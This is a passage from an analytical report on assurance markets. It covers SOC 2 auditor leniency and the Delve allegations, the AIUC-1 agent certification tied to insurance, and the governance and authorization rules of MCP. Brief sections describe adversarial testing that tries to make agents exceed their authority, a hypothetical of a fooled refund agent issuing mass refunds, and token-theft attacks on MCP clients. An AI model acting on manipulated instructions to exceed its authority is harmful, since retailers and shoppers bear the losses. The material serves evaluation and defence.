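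Governments have objected too. India's technology ministry defended eMudhra, one of very few Indian authorities that the major browsers trusted, and accused some social media accounts of fearmongering. The European Union considered requiring browsers to accept government-approved issuers automatically. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* reports the objection that this would override the browser makers' security expertise, and describes an amendment meant to keep them free to protect users.

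Defenders reply that browser makers use this power in public. Google published its reasons for distrusting Entrust with links to the incidents, gave months of notice and let companies override the decision on their own computers. Mozilla keeps a public file on each incident, where outsiders can question the certificate authority and read its answers. Several browser makers also judge each case separately, so if one treats an authority unfairly, the others might still trust it.

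This reply is persuasive about openness but weaker on accountability. A certificate authority that Chrome removes can answer the charges in public, but it still has to convince the company that removed it. Continued trust from Apple or Mozilla is also of little help to a site owner whose visitors mostly use Chrome.

Google has a further conflict of interest because it runs its own certificate authority, which competes with those that Chrome can exclude. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on December 3, gave authorities until March 15, 2027, to stop using a common type of key called P-256, or Chrome would no longer trust certificates that depended on it. Google's own authority also has to adapt and now steers customers away from one of its roots, according to Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026). Google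 didn't exempt itself this time, but it chose the deadline.

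## SOC 2: one security standard with competing auditors

A company that sells software to American businesses usually has to show them a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how the company protects customers' data. Buyers ask for SOC 2 so often that a vendor gains little by choosing an easier standard, but it can still choose a less demanding auditor. No browser maker or similar gatekeeper decides which auditors are good enough. In 2026 accountants warned that some auditors, competing on speed and price, were signing reports after doing little work. If they are right, weak auditing can make a standard less valuable even if it has no rival and its text stays the same.

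### What the report covers and who decides

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which also has an agreement with the sponsor of AIUC-1, owns the SOC 2 criteria. They cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system handles data correctly). A report can cover one or more of these subjects, as AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*.

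In a SOC 2 report, a licensed CPA gives an opinion on whether a company has the right controls and whether they work. Pawlicki stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification. The opinion provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, and in a Type II report it covers how the controls worked over a set period.

SOC 2 corrected some faults of an older standard, SAS 70. According to Zeltser, in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, the AICPA issued SAS 70 in 1992 for controls that could affect customers' financial statements, but companies began marketing it as proof of security. They also chose which controls the auditor would examine. SOC 2 introduced common criteria and required managers to make a written statement about their controls. The company still decides which systems the report covers, how its controls meet each criterion, and which auditor to hire.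 Zeltser adds that companies have an incentive to time the observation period to avoid a period they know went badly.

As with an agent certificate, Deskhand could exclude the tool that pays refunds from the scope and still show the retailer a genuine SOC 2 report.

### Software sold together with a fast audit

Companies used to prepare for a SOC 2 audit by collecting screenshots and filling in spreadsheets. Sacra's *Closing the Audit Handoff Gap*, a page of investor research, roughly estimates that this took about a year and cost $50,000 to $100,000. Vanta, Drata and others now sell software that connects to a company's systems and gathers much of the evidence automatically. This let startups afford a report they previously couldn't.

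The software is useful, but it doesn't replace an auditor. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) gives the example of a tool that confirms encryption is on for every database it monitors. Someone still has to check whether it monitors all the databases that matter. The point is sound, though KPMG has an interest in making it because it sells audits.

Most of the software companies aren't accounting firms, so they can't sign the reports. Some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and others refer clients to auditors, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026). The article counts dozens of these vendors, some of which promise compliance in weeks or even hours. The vendors advertise heavily. Scytale, for example, sent an LED truck around New York Tech Week to warn startups that a prospect had just asked for SOC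 2 (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*).

Reliable figures on current prices are scarce. An anonymous customer of Delve, a vendor that promised compliance in days, said the company's SOC 2 quote fell from $15,000 to $6,000 after the customer mentioned a competitor. The lower price also included a second standard, ISO 27001, and a 200-hour penetration test. One customer's account can't establish the market price, and this customer was accusing Delve of fraud.

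An auditor that relies on one company for referrals needs to please that company, which gives it more reason to be lenient than an auditor with many unrelated clients. Suppose a small accounting firm gets 300 clients a year from one software company and charges each $4,000 (invented numbers). If it fails one client and that client leaves, it loses $4,000. If the software company stops sending clients because too many of them fail, it loses $1.2 million.

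### The accountants' warning and the ethics guidance

The February article quotes several members of the AICPA's working group on SOC 2. The group's chair, Sean Linton, said there were signs that "fast and easy" might come at the expense of quality and objectivity. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, described template reports in which only the client's logo changed. Another member pointed out that a report is worthless to the company that bought it if a business partner rejects it.

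These accountants work for firms that compete with the fast auditors, and they would like to charge higher fees. The software vendors reply that they have made SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Neither side has published a count of weak reports, and Pawlicki maintains that most service organizations hire credible, experienced firms. The accountants' warning is therefore good evidence that auditors feel pressure to skip necessary work, but we can't reliably estimate from it how many do.

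The AICPA is exploring a "SOC Quality Center," a badge for participating audit firms. SOC 2 reports carry the same name whoever signs them, so a badge could help buyers notice who the auditor was. Lerner and Tirole's limit on leniency depends on buyers noticing this.

Guidance published in April, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, applies the profession's existing ethics code to deals between auditors and software vendors. It identifies several arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence:

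- a vendor sells a package that includes the examination and sets the auditor's fee;
- an auditor gets much of its work through one vendor's referrals, or has an exclusive relationship with it;
- a contract fixes a deadline without regard to how much evidence the auditor needs;
- the vendor may sit in on conversations between the auditor and the client.

Promising a "clean audit" or a "100% pass rate" may also break the code, even if the vendor makes the promise on the auditor's behalf. An auditor who can't reduce a serious threat to independence should turn down the work. Revised independence rules for this kind of engagement took effect on June 15, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Professional ethics*.

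The guidance describes the commercial pressure accurately, but the code binds accountants, and most of the vendors aren't accountants. The AICPA can influence those vendors only through the auditors who work with them. If one auditor refuses a bad contract, the vendor can offer it to another.

### The Delve affair

Delve started in 2023 and reached a valuation of $300 million in July 2025. It advertised AI agents that would collect evidence and write reports, and by January 2026 it said it had over 1,000 customers. In *The Delve Scandal*, an article for the business magazine Inc., Sherry reports that Delve's clients received an anonymous email in December 2025 with a spreadsheet that allegedly contained hundreds of leaked SOC 2 reports. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed the leak a few days later but told clients that their reports were still valid.

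On March 18, 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of those clients alleged that Delve "fakes compliance while creating the appearance of compliance" (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). According to the post, two audit firms had handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over the previous six months and approved whatever Delve gave them.

The leaked reports are the most substantial evidence. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, describes a text analysis that found nearly identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. The auditor's conclusions were word for word the same in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word. The accusers did the analysis themselves, and IANS does not describe an independent check.

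An auditor could test the controls at 259 companies properly and still paste the same paragraph into every report, so identical wording shows only that somebody copied text. Pasted wording is unlikely to explain everything if the reports also matched in their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, since 259 companies would rarely need exactly the same examination.

Delve denied the main claims on March 20. It said overlap was normal because compliance platforms start clients with a common set of controls. Kaushik later conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown too fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to." He also accused an attacker of buying Delve's service under false pretenses, stealing its data and running a smear campaign with fabricated claims.

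| Allegation | Delve's answer | What Delve said it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote auditors' conclusions before the evidence was in | It doesn't issue reports; independent auditors are responsible for the opinions | Stopped automation that interacts with audits |
| It supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place | The documents were templates for customers to edit | Made clearer that templates are only starting points |
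| Its auditors approved reports without real checks | Customers could choose their own auditor or an independent, accredited firm from its network | Removed firms that didn't meet its standards; offered free repeat audits |

None of these changes proves an allegation, since a company under attack might make them just to calm its customers. But Kaushik's account of the theft describes the spreadsheet as Delve's own, which settles where the leaked material came from. What it means and how someone got it are still in dispute.

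Some customers then looked at their own security. Wispr Flow, which makes dictation software, reported gaps "between policy and implementation," according to Sherry. The gaps support the claim that some reports were too favorable, although honest audits can miss gaps too. According to its *Timeline for New SOC 2 Audit* (2026), Wispr Flow ordered a completely fresh audit, using Drata's software and a different audit firm. Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta* announced that LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, would also recertify through another vendor and look for independent auditors.

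The larger accusation of fraud was still unproven on May 21, as Chio (2026) noted in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Earlier that month, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) also referred only to "allegations". The anonymous author's motives are also uncertain. Sherry mentions speculation that the author had ties to a competitor, and Delve's competitors did gain some of its customers.

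### Why buyers kept accepting the reports

Chio, who runs a company that sells vendor-risk software, says purchasing teams demand a SOC 2 report, receive it and move on, when they should ask whether the vendor does what the report describes. Zeltser similarly observes that SOC 2 became a checkbox in questionnaires, so many companies aimed to pass rather than to show they had a strong security program.

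Reading a report properly takes time and expertise. KPMG advises buyers to compare the report's scope with the systems they rely on, and to look at how the auditor tested each control. An auditor has weak evidence if they only asked the client's staff whether a control worked, or inspected a single example. One security alert, for instance, shows that the company has an alarm system, but not that anybody responded to its alarms all year.

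Confidentiality makes weak reports harder to spot. SOC 2 reports are for specified parties who know the system, so a buyer normally sees its own vendors' reports and few others. A copied report can look reasonable by itself. The similarities in Delve's reports became obvious only when a leak let people compare hundreds of them. A large buyer could compare reports from several vendors that used the same auditor, but a small buyer may never receive two such reports.

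The purchasing staff also have little to lose by accepting a weak report. They can show their own auditors that they collected one. They might face awkward questions for approving a vendor with no report, but probably not for trusting a bad report that everyone else accepted.

Some vendors were also at fault. DeepDelver admits that its author's company adopted Delve's ready-made policies, knowing they were inaccurate, because it didn't have time to rewrite them. The company also closed deals with the help of a web page that exaggerated its security. These admissions are more credible because they make the author look worse. A careful audit would have taken the company more time and possibly lost it sales, so it had little reason to complain until the leak threatened to expose it.

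Buyers and vendors reacted once the accusations were public. Within days, several customers left Delve or ordered new audits, though nobody had proved the accusations. Reputation therefore matters in this market, but here it affected customers' choices only after an anonymous leak. Delve, whose name customers knew, also suffered more visibly than the audit firms that had signed the reports.

### Whether peer review can restore quality

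The profession's main check on auditors is peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm examine samples of its work. The AICPA requires firms in its program to have a peer review every three years. Some states also require it. The Delaware Division of Professional Regulation's *Peer Review Program Information*, for example, lists a completed review as a condition for renewing a firm's license.

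In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers to examine audit firms' SOC 2 work more closely. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that checking one SOC 2 file often isn't enough. Reviewers should now ask about a firm's software vendors and whether it finishes examinations implausibly fast. If they see warning signs, they may take several files, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm didn't tailor its work to each client, as professional standards require. The reviewer would then probably call those engagements "nonconforming."

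By this criterion, Delve's argument about common templates wouldn't excuse its auditors if they had also copied their tests. An auditor still has to design an examination around each client's risks, even though clients may start from the same controls.

Firms still come up for review every three years. Starting June 1, AICPA staff planned to check the scheduled reviews for firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. A firm that finished its review in May 2026 might therefore not face the new procedures until 2029.

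A nonconforming finding makes the firm's review more likely to report a deficiency. The firm may then have to revise its quality controls or let an outsider examine its completed work. State boards can go further. Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public meetings, reports that California's accountancy board sends every failed review to its enforcement division. But penalties for weak SOC 2 work seem rare. Zeltser, who follows the field closely, knew of no firm that had faced discipline for lax examinations.

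Reviewing five files can be enough to catch wholesale copying, because even two identical reports would raise suspicion, but it is much less likely to catch occasional cheating. If a firm did no real testing for one client in ten but varied the wording, a random sample of five would include none of the bad reports 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Vendors whose software writes reports could also start varying the text, which would make comparing the wording ineffective without improving the audits.

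Peer review can't directly stop anyone who never joined the program from signing fraudulent reports. Pawlicki says that CPAs outside peer review, and people who falsely present themselves as CPAs, violate state law if they do this. State authorities are responsible for catching them. Even for firms in the program, peer review resembles only one part of the Gujarat experiment, the rechecks, because clients still choose and pay their auditors.

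The AICPA has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments due in mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. KPMG expects the changes to streamline the criteria and cover newer technologies such as AI. The changes could make reports more relevant to a company like Deskhand, but an auditor who doesn't test the current criteria may not test the revised ones.

There may also be too few reviewers for the extra work. The New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) reproduces the AICPA Peer Review Board's proposed plan for 2027–2030, which lists SOC reporting as an area where reviewers need more preparation. Nearly half of the reviewers who handle the most reviews are over 60, and many plan to retire within five years. The board wants to recruit and train replacements and use AI to cut paperwork. It acknowledges that having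 fewer reviewers could make reviews slower, less consistent and less credible.

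## AIUC-1: an agent certificate tied to insurance

AIUC-1 has two features that SOC 2 lacks. Its sponsor, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), tests each agent by trying to make it misbehave. AIUC also sells insurance for agents, so it could lose money when it certifies a bad one. This discourages leniency more strongly if AIUC pays a larger share of each claim.

AIUC, a venture-backed startup, launched the standard in 2025. In July 2026 it commented on a report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* explains how certification works and reproduces the requirements in the standard's July 15 release.

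### What the standard requires

The July release has 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Block harmful or out-of-scope answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs and name who approves changes |
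| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks |

Some AIUC-1 requirements are mandatory and others optional, and which ones apply depends on what the agent can do and where it runs. Each requirement separates controls that a vendor should have from controls that it may add. Although AIUC wrote the standard for agents, most of it concerns what a system reveals or outputs, or what records the vendor keeps. Only about four requirements mainly limit or test what an agent can access and do.

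AIUC-1 is less demanding than free guidance on two subjects. Singapore's framework calls for a person to approve high-stakes actions in advance, and OWASP recommends logs that nobody can alter. Both are optional controls in AIUC-1. Its requirement to let users pause or stop the agent is also optional.

Unlike the six efforts compared earlier, AIUC-1 requires outside testing. Six of its requirements call for third-party tests at least every three months. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells AIUC-1 audits, the auditor also reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The certificate lasts 12 months, as Fin explains, but lapses if the vendor skips the quarterly tests.

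### A refund limit and a weapons check

Requirement D003 is the most relevant to Deskhand because it covers unauthorized actions through tools. A vendor should restrict its agent to approved tools, check the details of each call before carrying it out, enforce rate limits and transaction caps, and log every call. It may also have a person approve sensitive operations.

AIUC's filing uses an unauthorized refund as its example. Deskhand could comply with D003 by checking that each order belongs to the shopper who is asking and by capping refunds at $200. But D003 gives no figures for caps or rates. If Deskhand allowed 500 refunds an hour, a thief who had fooled the agent could take $100,000 in that time. An auditor might object, but would have to decide what limit was acceptable.

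Under a companion requirement, D004, an outside tester checks every quarter whether D003's limits hold by trying to make the agent exceed its authority. D004 sets no pass mark, but the vendor must document the results and what it did about them.

F002, on catastrophic misuse, is much weaker. It aims to stop people from using an agent to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the only control a vendor should have under it is a set of test results from the developer of the underlying model. Deskhand could file those results and never test its own agent. That is sensible for a refund agent, but a company selling an agent for laboratory research could file the same document, even if its own changes had weakened the model's safeguards.

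AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that tests of a model don't establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled, but F002 relies on such tests. F002 supports Zeltser's warning that paperwork alone can satisfy some requirements on society and safety. The warning applies less to the July safety requirements, because 3 of the 12 require outside tests.

### What the tests and the scope can miss

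AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki page, quotes the software company UiPath's announcement of its own certification, which mentions more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios. Suppose an agent passed 2,000 such tests without a failure, and the tests were a random sample of the attacks it would face. Its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.15%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also choose their methods instead of sampling them at random, so the difficulty of the tests matters more than their number.

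The agent can also change between tests. If Deskhand switched to a new model the day after a quarterly test, the new version could run for almost three months before an outsider examined it, unless AIUC called for an extra test. In the meantime, AIUC-1 has the vendor test and approve the change internally. AIUC advises financial institutions to reassess the affected controls whenever a model, prompt or tool changes materially, which is a better rule for agents than a fixed schedule.

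Deskhand's description of its agent determines what the auditor examines and which requirements apply. The Cloud Security Alliance describes AIUC-1 as an evaluation of specific agent deployments, so a certificate for one of Deskhand's agents wouldn't cover the others. In its filing, AIUC recommends a broad boundary that includes tools, permissions, memory and connected systems. Such a boundary would have included the account recovery system behind Instagram's support tool, but a vendor still has a reason to draw a narrower one.

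### How the requirements changed during 2026

AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so comparing versions might show whether competition is making it stricter or weaker. In March, Aguardic, a compliance software company, counted 49 requirements, including 7 on data and privacy and 9 on security. By July, each of those two domains had one more requirement. The numbering suggests the additions were A008, on leaked passwords and other secrets, and B010, on security flaws in code that an agent writes.

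In its first-quarter update, AIUC merged two requirements into others. One covered records of who approved changes to a system, and its substance remains in the requirement that absorbed it. The other covered sharing transparency reports. AIUC merged it into E017, which is optional, and vendors may now add a policy on sharing the documents with outsiders but don't have to. If sharing used to be mandatory, this change loosened the standard.

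The standard now covers more subjects but shows little sign of demanding higher performance on any of them. Judge-Lord and colleagues drew the same distinction for timber labels. AIUC could also make its tests harder or easier without changing the standard's text, and that would matter more than the number of requirements. Some of the text is out of date despite quarterly updates. The July version still suggests a 2023 NIST list of attacks as a model, although AIUC's own filing cites the 2025 edition.

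### Who does each job and who pays the claims

| Job | Who does it | What the job offers in return for leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Write and update the standard | AIUC | Easier requirements attract more vendors |
| Approve auditors | AIUC | More auditors can bring in more clients |
| Audit the controls | An approved auditor that the vendor picks | Repeat business |
| Test the agent | AIUC | Fewer clients fail and leave |
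| Issue the certificate | AIUC | More certification income |
| Sell the insurance | AIUC | More premiums, less any claims that AIUC bears |

When KPMG announced that AIUC had certified one of KPMG's AI products, it described AIUC's business as certification, auditing and insurance. AIUC therefore earns money from companies it examines. AIUC's filing discloses a commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance, but it doesn't mention selling insurance, what certification costs, or who pays when a certified agent causes a loss.

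Many insurance startups price and issue policies for a larger insurer, which bears the losses and pays the startup a commission. Only some of these deals make the commission depend on claims.

Public sources don't make clear which arrangement AIUC uses, but outside insurers probably carry most of any large loss. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC has raised $40 million and repeats the company's premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage, five times the amount raised. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with guests from AIUC and Schellman, also discussed Lloyd's of London, a market whose members often take on the risk of policies that other companies sell. Neither fact establishes how much of a loss AIUC itself would bear, and the founders' main argument depends on that share.

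### The founders' case for insurance

According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC's founders argue that the company would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. A certifier that expects to pay for failures has a reason to test hard. Neely, drawing on an interview with co-founder Rune Kvist, adds that insurance also puts pressure on vendors. An insurer can raise the premium for every weakness it finds, so Deskhand might save money by fixing a flaw that wouldn't have kept it from being certified.

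Tying safety checks to insurance has good precedents. Benjamin Franklin helped found a fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752 that inspected houses and charged more for risky ones. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles startups, compares AIUC's work to the crash-test ratings that helped car buyers judge safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, one of the two American bodies that publish those ratings, is funded by car insurers, generally buys its test cars from dealers, and doesn't charge carmakers for ratings. The comparison therefore supports insurer-funded testing better than it supports AIUC, which gets part of its income from the companies it certifies.

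Whether AIUC gains by passing a doubtful agent depends on its share of the losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that passing the agent would earn AIUC $40,000 a year and add a 1% chance of a $5 million claim, for an expected claim of $50,000. AIUC would lose $10,000 on average if it bore the whole claim, but gain $35,000 if it bore a tenth.

An outside insurer that bore the other nine-tenths would have its own reason to inspect AIUC's tests, and it could stop backing the policies if claims were too high. That might give AIUC nearly as strong a reason to test carefully as paying the claims itself would. But both incentives apply only when the certified company buys the insurance. If it doesn't and its agent fails, AIUC's reputation may suffer somewhat, but AIUC has no claim to pay.

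### How soon claims would expose a lenient certifier

Serious failures are rare in any one company, so a small insurer learns slowly how well certification limits risk. Suppose it insures 20 vendors. If strict certification leaves each with a 1% chance of a serious claim per year, the chance of a year without claims is 82%. If lenient certification triples the risk to 3%, that chance is still 54%, so one year without claims is weak evidence that certification is strict. Over five years, the chance of no claims falls to 37% under strict certification and 5% under lenient certification, which makes the difference much easier to see.

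The podcast with AIUC and Schellman also covered synthetic loss data, meaning simulated losses that can stand in for a missing claims history. These simulations help an insurer set an initial price, but they can't show that a certifier has become too lenient, because they depend on assumptions about how often certified agents fail.

Agents that share a model might also fail together. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board about this risk and recommended tracking how many institutions rely on the same model or platform. If one new attack worked on most of the insured agents, an insurer could go years with few claims, while the lenient certificates stayed in circulation, and then get many claims in a week.

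Policies also cover only part of the harm. An insurer with a $10 million policy limit would pay the same for a $200 million disaster as for a $10 million one, so it would have a financial interest in preventing only a twentieth of the larger loss. Insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing and problems the client already knew about, and may exclude risks they can't price. Neely advises chief executives to ask who insures an agent and what the policy excludes.

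Some losses never become claims. If nobody traced a leak of shoppers' addresses to Deskhand's agent, Deskhand's insurer would pay nothing. So insurance, like an auditor's reputation, gives AIUC a stronger reason to test refund limits than to test privacy.

### Whether the roles conflict

According to Zeltser, the security executive Zack Korman has argued that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings paid for by the companies being rated. He also points out that AIUC approves its own auditors, whereas outside bodies accredit the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI, which audits companies for AIUC-1, holds accreditation from three such bodies for its ISO/IEC 42001 work.

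The critics are right that AIUC could relax several parts of the process at once with little risk of detection, because no separate organization could notice if it both approved lenient auditors and tested agents with simpler attacks. AIUC warns in its filing that reliance on a few testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence." Having one company test every agent certified to a standard creates that risk.

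But "at every step" goes too far. Under AIUC-1, vendors can pick a lenient auditor, but AIUC runs every vendor's tests, so they can't shop for a lenient tester. In Chile, a smaller share of cars passed inspection when drivers in each area had only one inspector to go to. AIUC's control of testing should therefore prevent some of the shopping that is a problem for SOC 2. The comparison is imperfect because Chilean drivers needed to pass, while Deskhand can use another standard or none. To the extent that AIUC pays claims, its interests as an insurer also counteract its interests as a certifier.

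Insurance creates another conflict of interest that the founders' argument doesn't address. If the policy covers the same systems as the certificate, AIUC might want to conclude after an incident that the failed component was out of scope, because that would protect both the certificate's reputation and AIUC's money. A vague scope would then hurt the client when it needed to make a claim.

AIUC could answer much of this criticism by publishing how many agents fail its first round of tests and what share of claims it bears. A neutral laboratory could also repeat some of its tests, as engineering colleges did with the factory auditors' tests in Gujarat. AIUC itself advises regulators that assessors should be open about their independence, conflicts of interest and testing methods.

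### Insurance without the certificate

Vendors can buy AI insurance elsewhere. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In April 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover for errors by AI tools such as chatbots, backed by insurers at Lloyd's. Both companies started offering this insurance before AIUC-1 existed, and both do their own assessments of the AI systems.

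This competition weakens AIUC's influence over vendors. If AIUC charged Deskhand more because its agent did badly in the tests, Deskhand could look for an insurer that asked fewer questions. Insurers compete for clients too, and one eager to grow may underprice a new risk for years before the claims arrive.

Rival insurers could also provide the best evidence that the certificate works. An insurer that earns nothing from certification would have little reason to offer certified vendors a discount unless it expected fewer or smaller claims from them. Its discount would be stronger evidence than one from AIUC, which wants to sell certificates as well as policies.

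### Who has adopted it

In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, according to AgentCertified. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accounting firms, announced its certificate on May 6, and BlackLine followed on November 18 (Bramwell, 2026). Fieldguide and BlackLine each claimed to be the first certified company in its category, and KPMG claimed to be the first among the Big Four accounting firms. A certificate is especially useful for marketing while few competitors have one.

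The pool of auditors has also grown. Schellman was the first, Coalfire (2026) announced provisional approval on May 13, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on November 4. With BSI, vendors have at least four firms to compare, which makes it easier to shop for a lenient auditor than when Schellman was the only choice.

AIUC's consortium of security executives had more than 250 members by the time of KPMG's announcement. Some members work for large companies that buy agents, so the consortium could create pressure for strict tests. For that to happen, members would have to get their companies to demand the certificate and read the reports, which membership doesn't commit them to do.

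On June 30, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 to STAR, its public registry of security assessments. Buyers can now find certificates more easily, but the alliance helped develop the standard, so the listing isn't an independent endorsement.

### The agreement with the accountants

On October 19, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance certification, which they described as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). "Independent" describes the accountants better than AIUC, given AIUC's other roles.

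The deal could raise the standard that most software buyers rely on. A retailer that already asks for SOC 2 might start getting evidence from attacks on the agent, which SOC 2 alone doesn't supply. The combined product may also give AIUC-1 outside checks that AIUC's own approval of auditors lacks, because certified public accountants have an ethics code and peer review.

So far, though, it looks like a bundle of two standards, and combining them makes neither one stricter. Clients still choose the accountant for a SOC 2 report, and the software vendors that sell fast audits could add another product to their packages. If buyers come to treat the combination as a single pass, a careful test of the agent could make a careless audit of the company behind it seem more credible.

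The value of combining a SOC 2 report with an AIUC-1 certificate also depends on whether both cover the same system. Deskhand could have an accountant review its customer database but leave the refund tool out of the SOC 2 report, then have AIUC test the refund agent on a copy with made-up customer data. Both results might be accurate, but nobody would have checked whether the live agent could disclose one customer's address to another.

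## Agent protocols and payment rules set by technology platforms

AIUC can refuse Deskhand a certificate, but it can't stop Deskhand's agent from working. Companies that own the platforms agents depend on have more power. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell models and choose which outside tools to list in their products, and Visa and Mastercard set the terms for card payments. These companies also wrote many of the technical standards that agents use to connect to tools, communicate with other agents and spend shoppers' money. They could enforce strict safety rules, but they usually earn more when more agents connect and buy things.

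### What MCP and A2A do

Without a common protocol, Deskhand would have to write separate code to connect its agent to each retailer's order system. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each retailer puts a program called an MCP server in front of its system. The server lists its tools, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and the information each one needs. Software inside the agent, called an MCP client, reads the list, sends the model's requests to the server and brings back the results. Any agent with an MCP client can in principle use any MCP server.

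Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different companies pass work to each other. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. A shopper's personal agent could read the card of Deskhand's agent, ask it for a refund and answer its questions, without accessing the retailer's order system.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, when that foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation to oversee MCP and related projects. By then, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted MCP, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and also donated it to the Linux Foundation. IBM's rival protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation on August 17, 2026, according to that foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

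MCP's growth fits the theory of network effects. Its maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But new protocols keep appearing for other jobs. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) covers one that Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are also helping to develop. Edwards's *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (2026) calls the whole field a land grab in progress.

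### Who has a vote at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists the tiers in which companies buy influence over the foundation. The fees below are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Fee | Role in governance |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limited to eight) | $350,000 | A board seat each and full voting rights on key decisions |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared board seat |
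| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | Working groups; may nominate committee representatives |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities, governments) | None | No vote |

The eight founding Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each also has a representative on the committee that reviews new projects, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley, who works for Amazon, chairs the board. By August 2026 the foundation had 247 members (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). The Gold members among the other 239 shared one board seat, and the rest had none.

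The board controls the budget and strategy. Maintainers, several of whom work for Anthropic or OpenAI, write MCP itself. The foundation argues that open governance protects users of a protocol from any single vendor's product decisions. That is plausible, because Google and Microsoft would object if Anthropic changed MCP to favor Claude. But all eight Platinum members build or use agents, so they share an interest in making agents easy to connect. Environmental and social groups hold two-thirds of the votes in the forest certification scheme FSC, whereas people whose data passes through MCP servers have no comparable bloc.

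### How MCP's login rules changed

Authentication establishes who is calling a server, and authorization determines what the caller may do. If a retailer's order server had neither, anyone who found it online could look up shoppers' addresses. How MCP handles both is a good test of whether convergence on one protocol made the rules stricter.

The first release, Model Context Protocol (2024), left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and let developers make their own arrangements. In March 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) added authorization rules based on OAuth, a widely used system that lets an app act on someone's account with a limited token instead of a password.

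The authorization specification's "must" rules, such as encrypting the login pages, applied only to servers that followed it. Authorization was optional, and web-based servers that offered it "should" follow the specification. In technical standards, "should" permits exceptions for good reasons. The current text, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), also makes authorization optional and uses "should" for web-based servers that offer it.

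| Version | Is authorization required? | Main change for those that use it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Not covered | None |
| March 2025 | Optional | OAuth 2.1, with encrypted login pages |
| June 2025 | Optional | Clients must state which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | Optional | Clients can request extra permissions as they need them |
| July 2026 | Optional | Clients must check who issued a login response |

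The June 2025 change aimed to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). The July 2026 change addresses a similar attack, in which an attacker tricks a client into sending a login code to the wrong place. The client must now compare the name of the login server that answered with the one it expected. However, login servers only "should" include their names. If a server omits its name and never advertised that it would include it, the client may continue the login. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later version.

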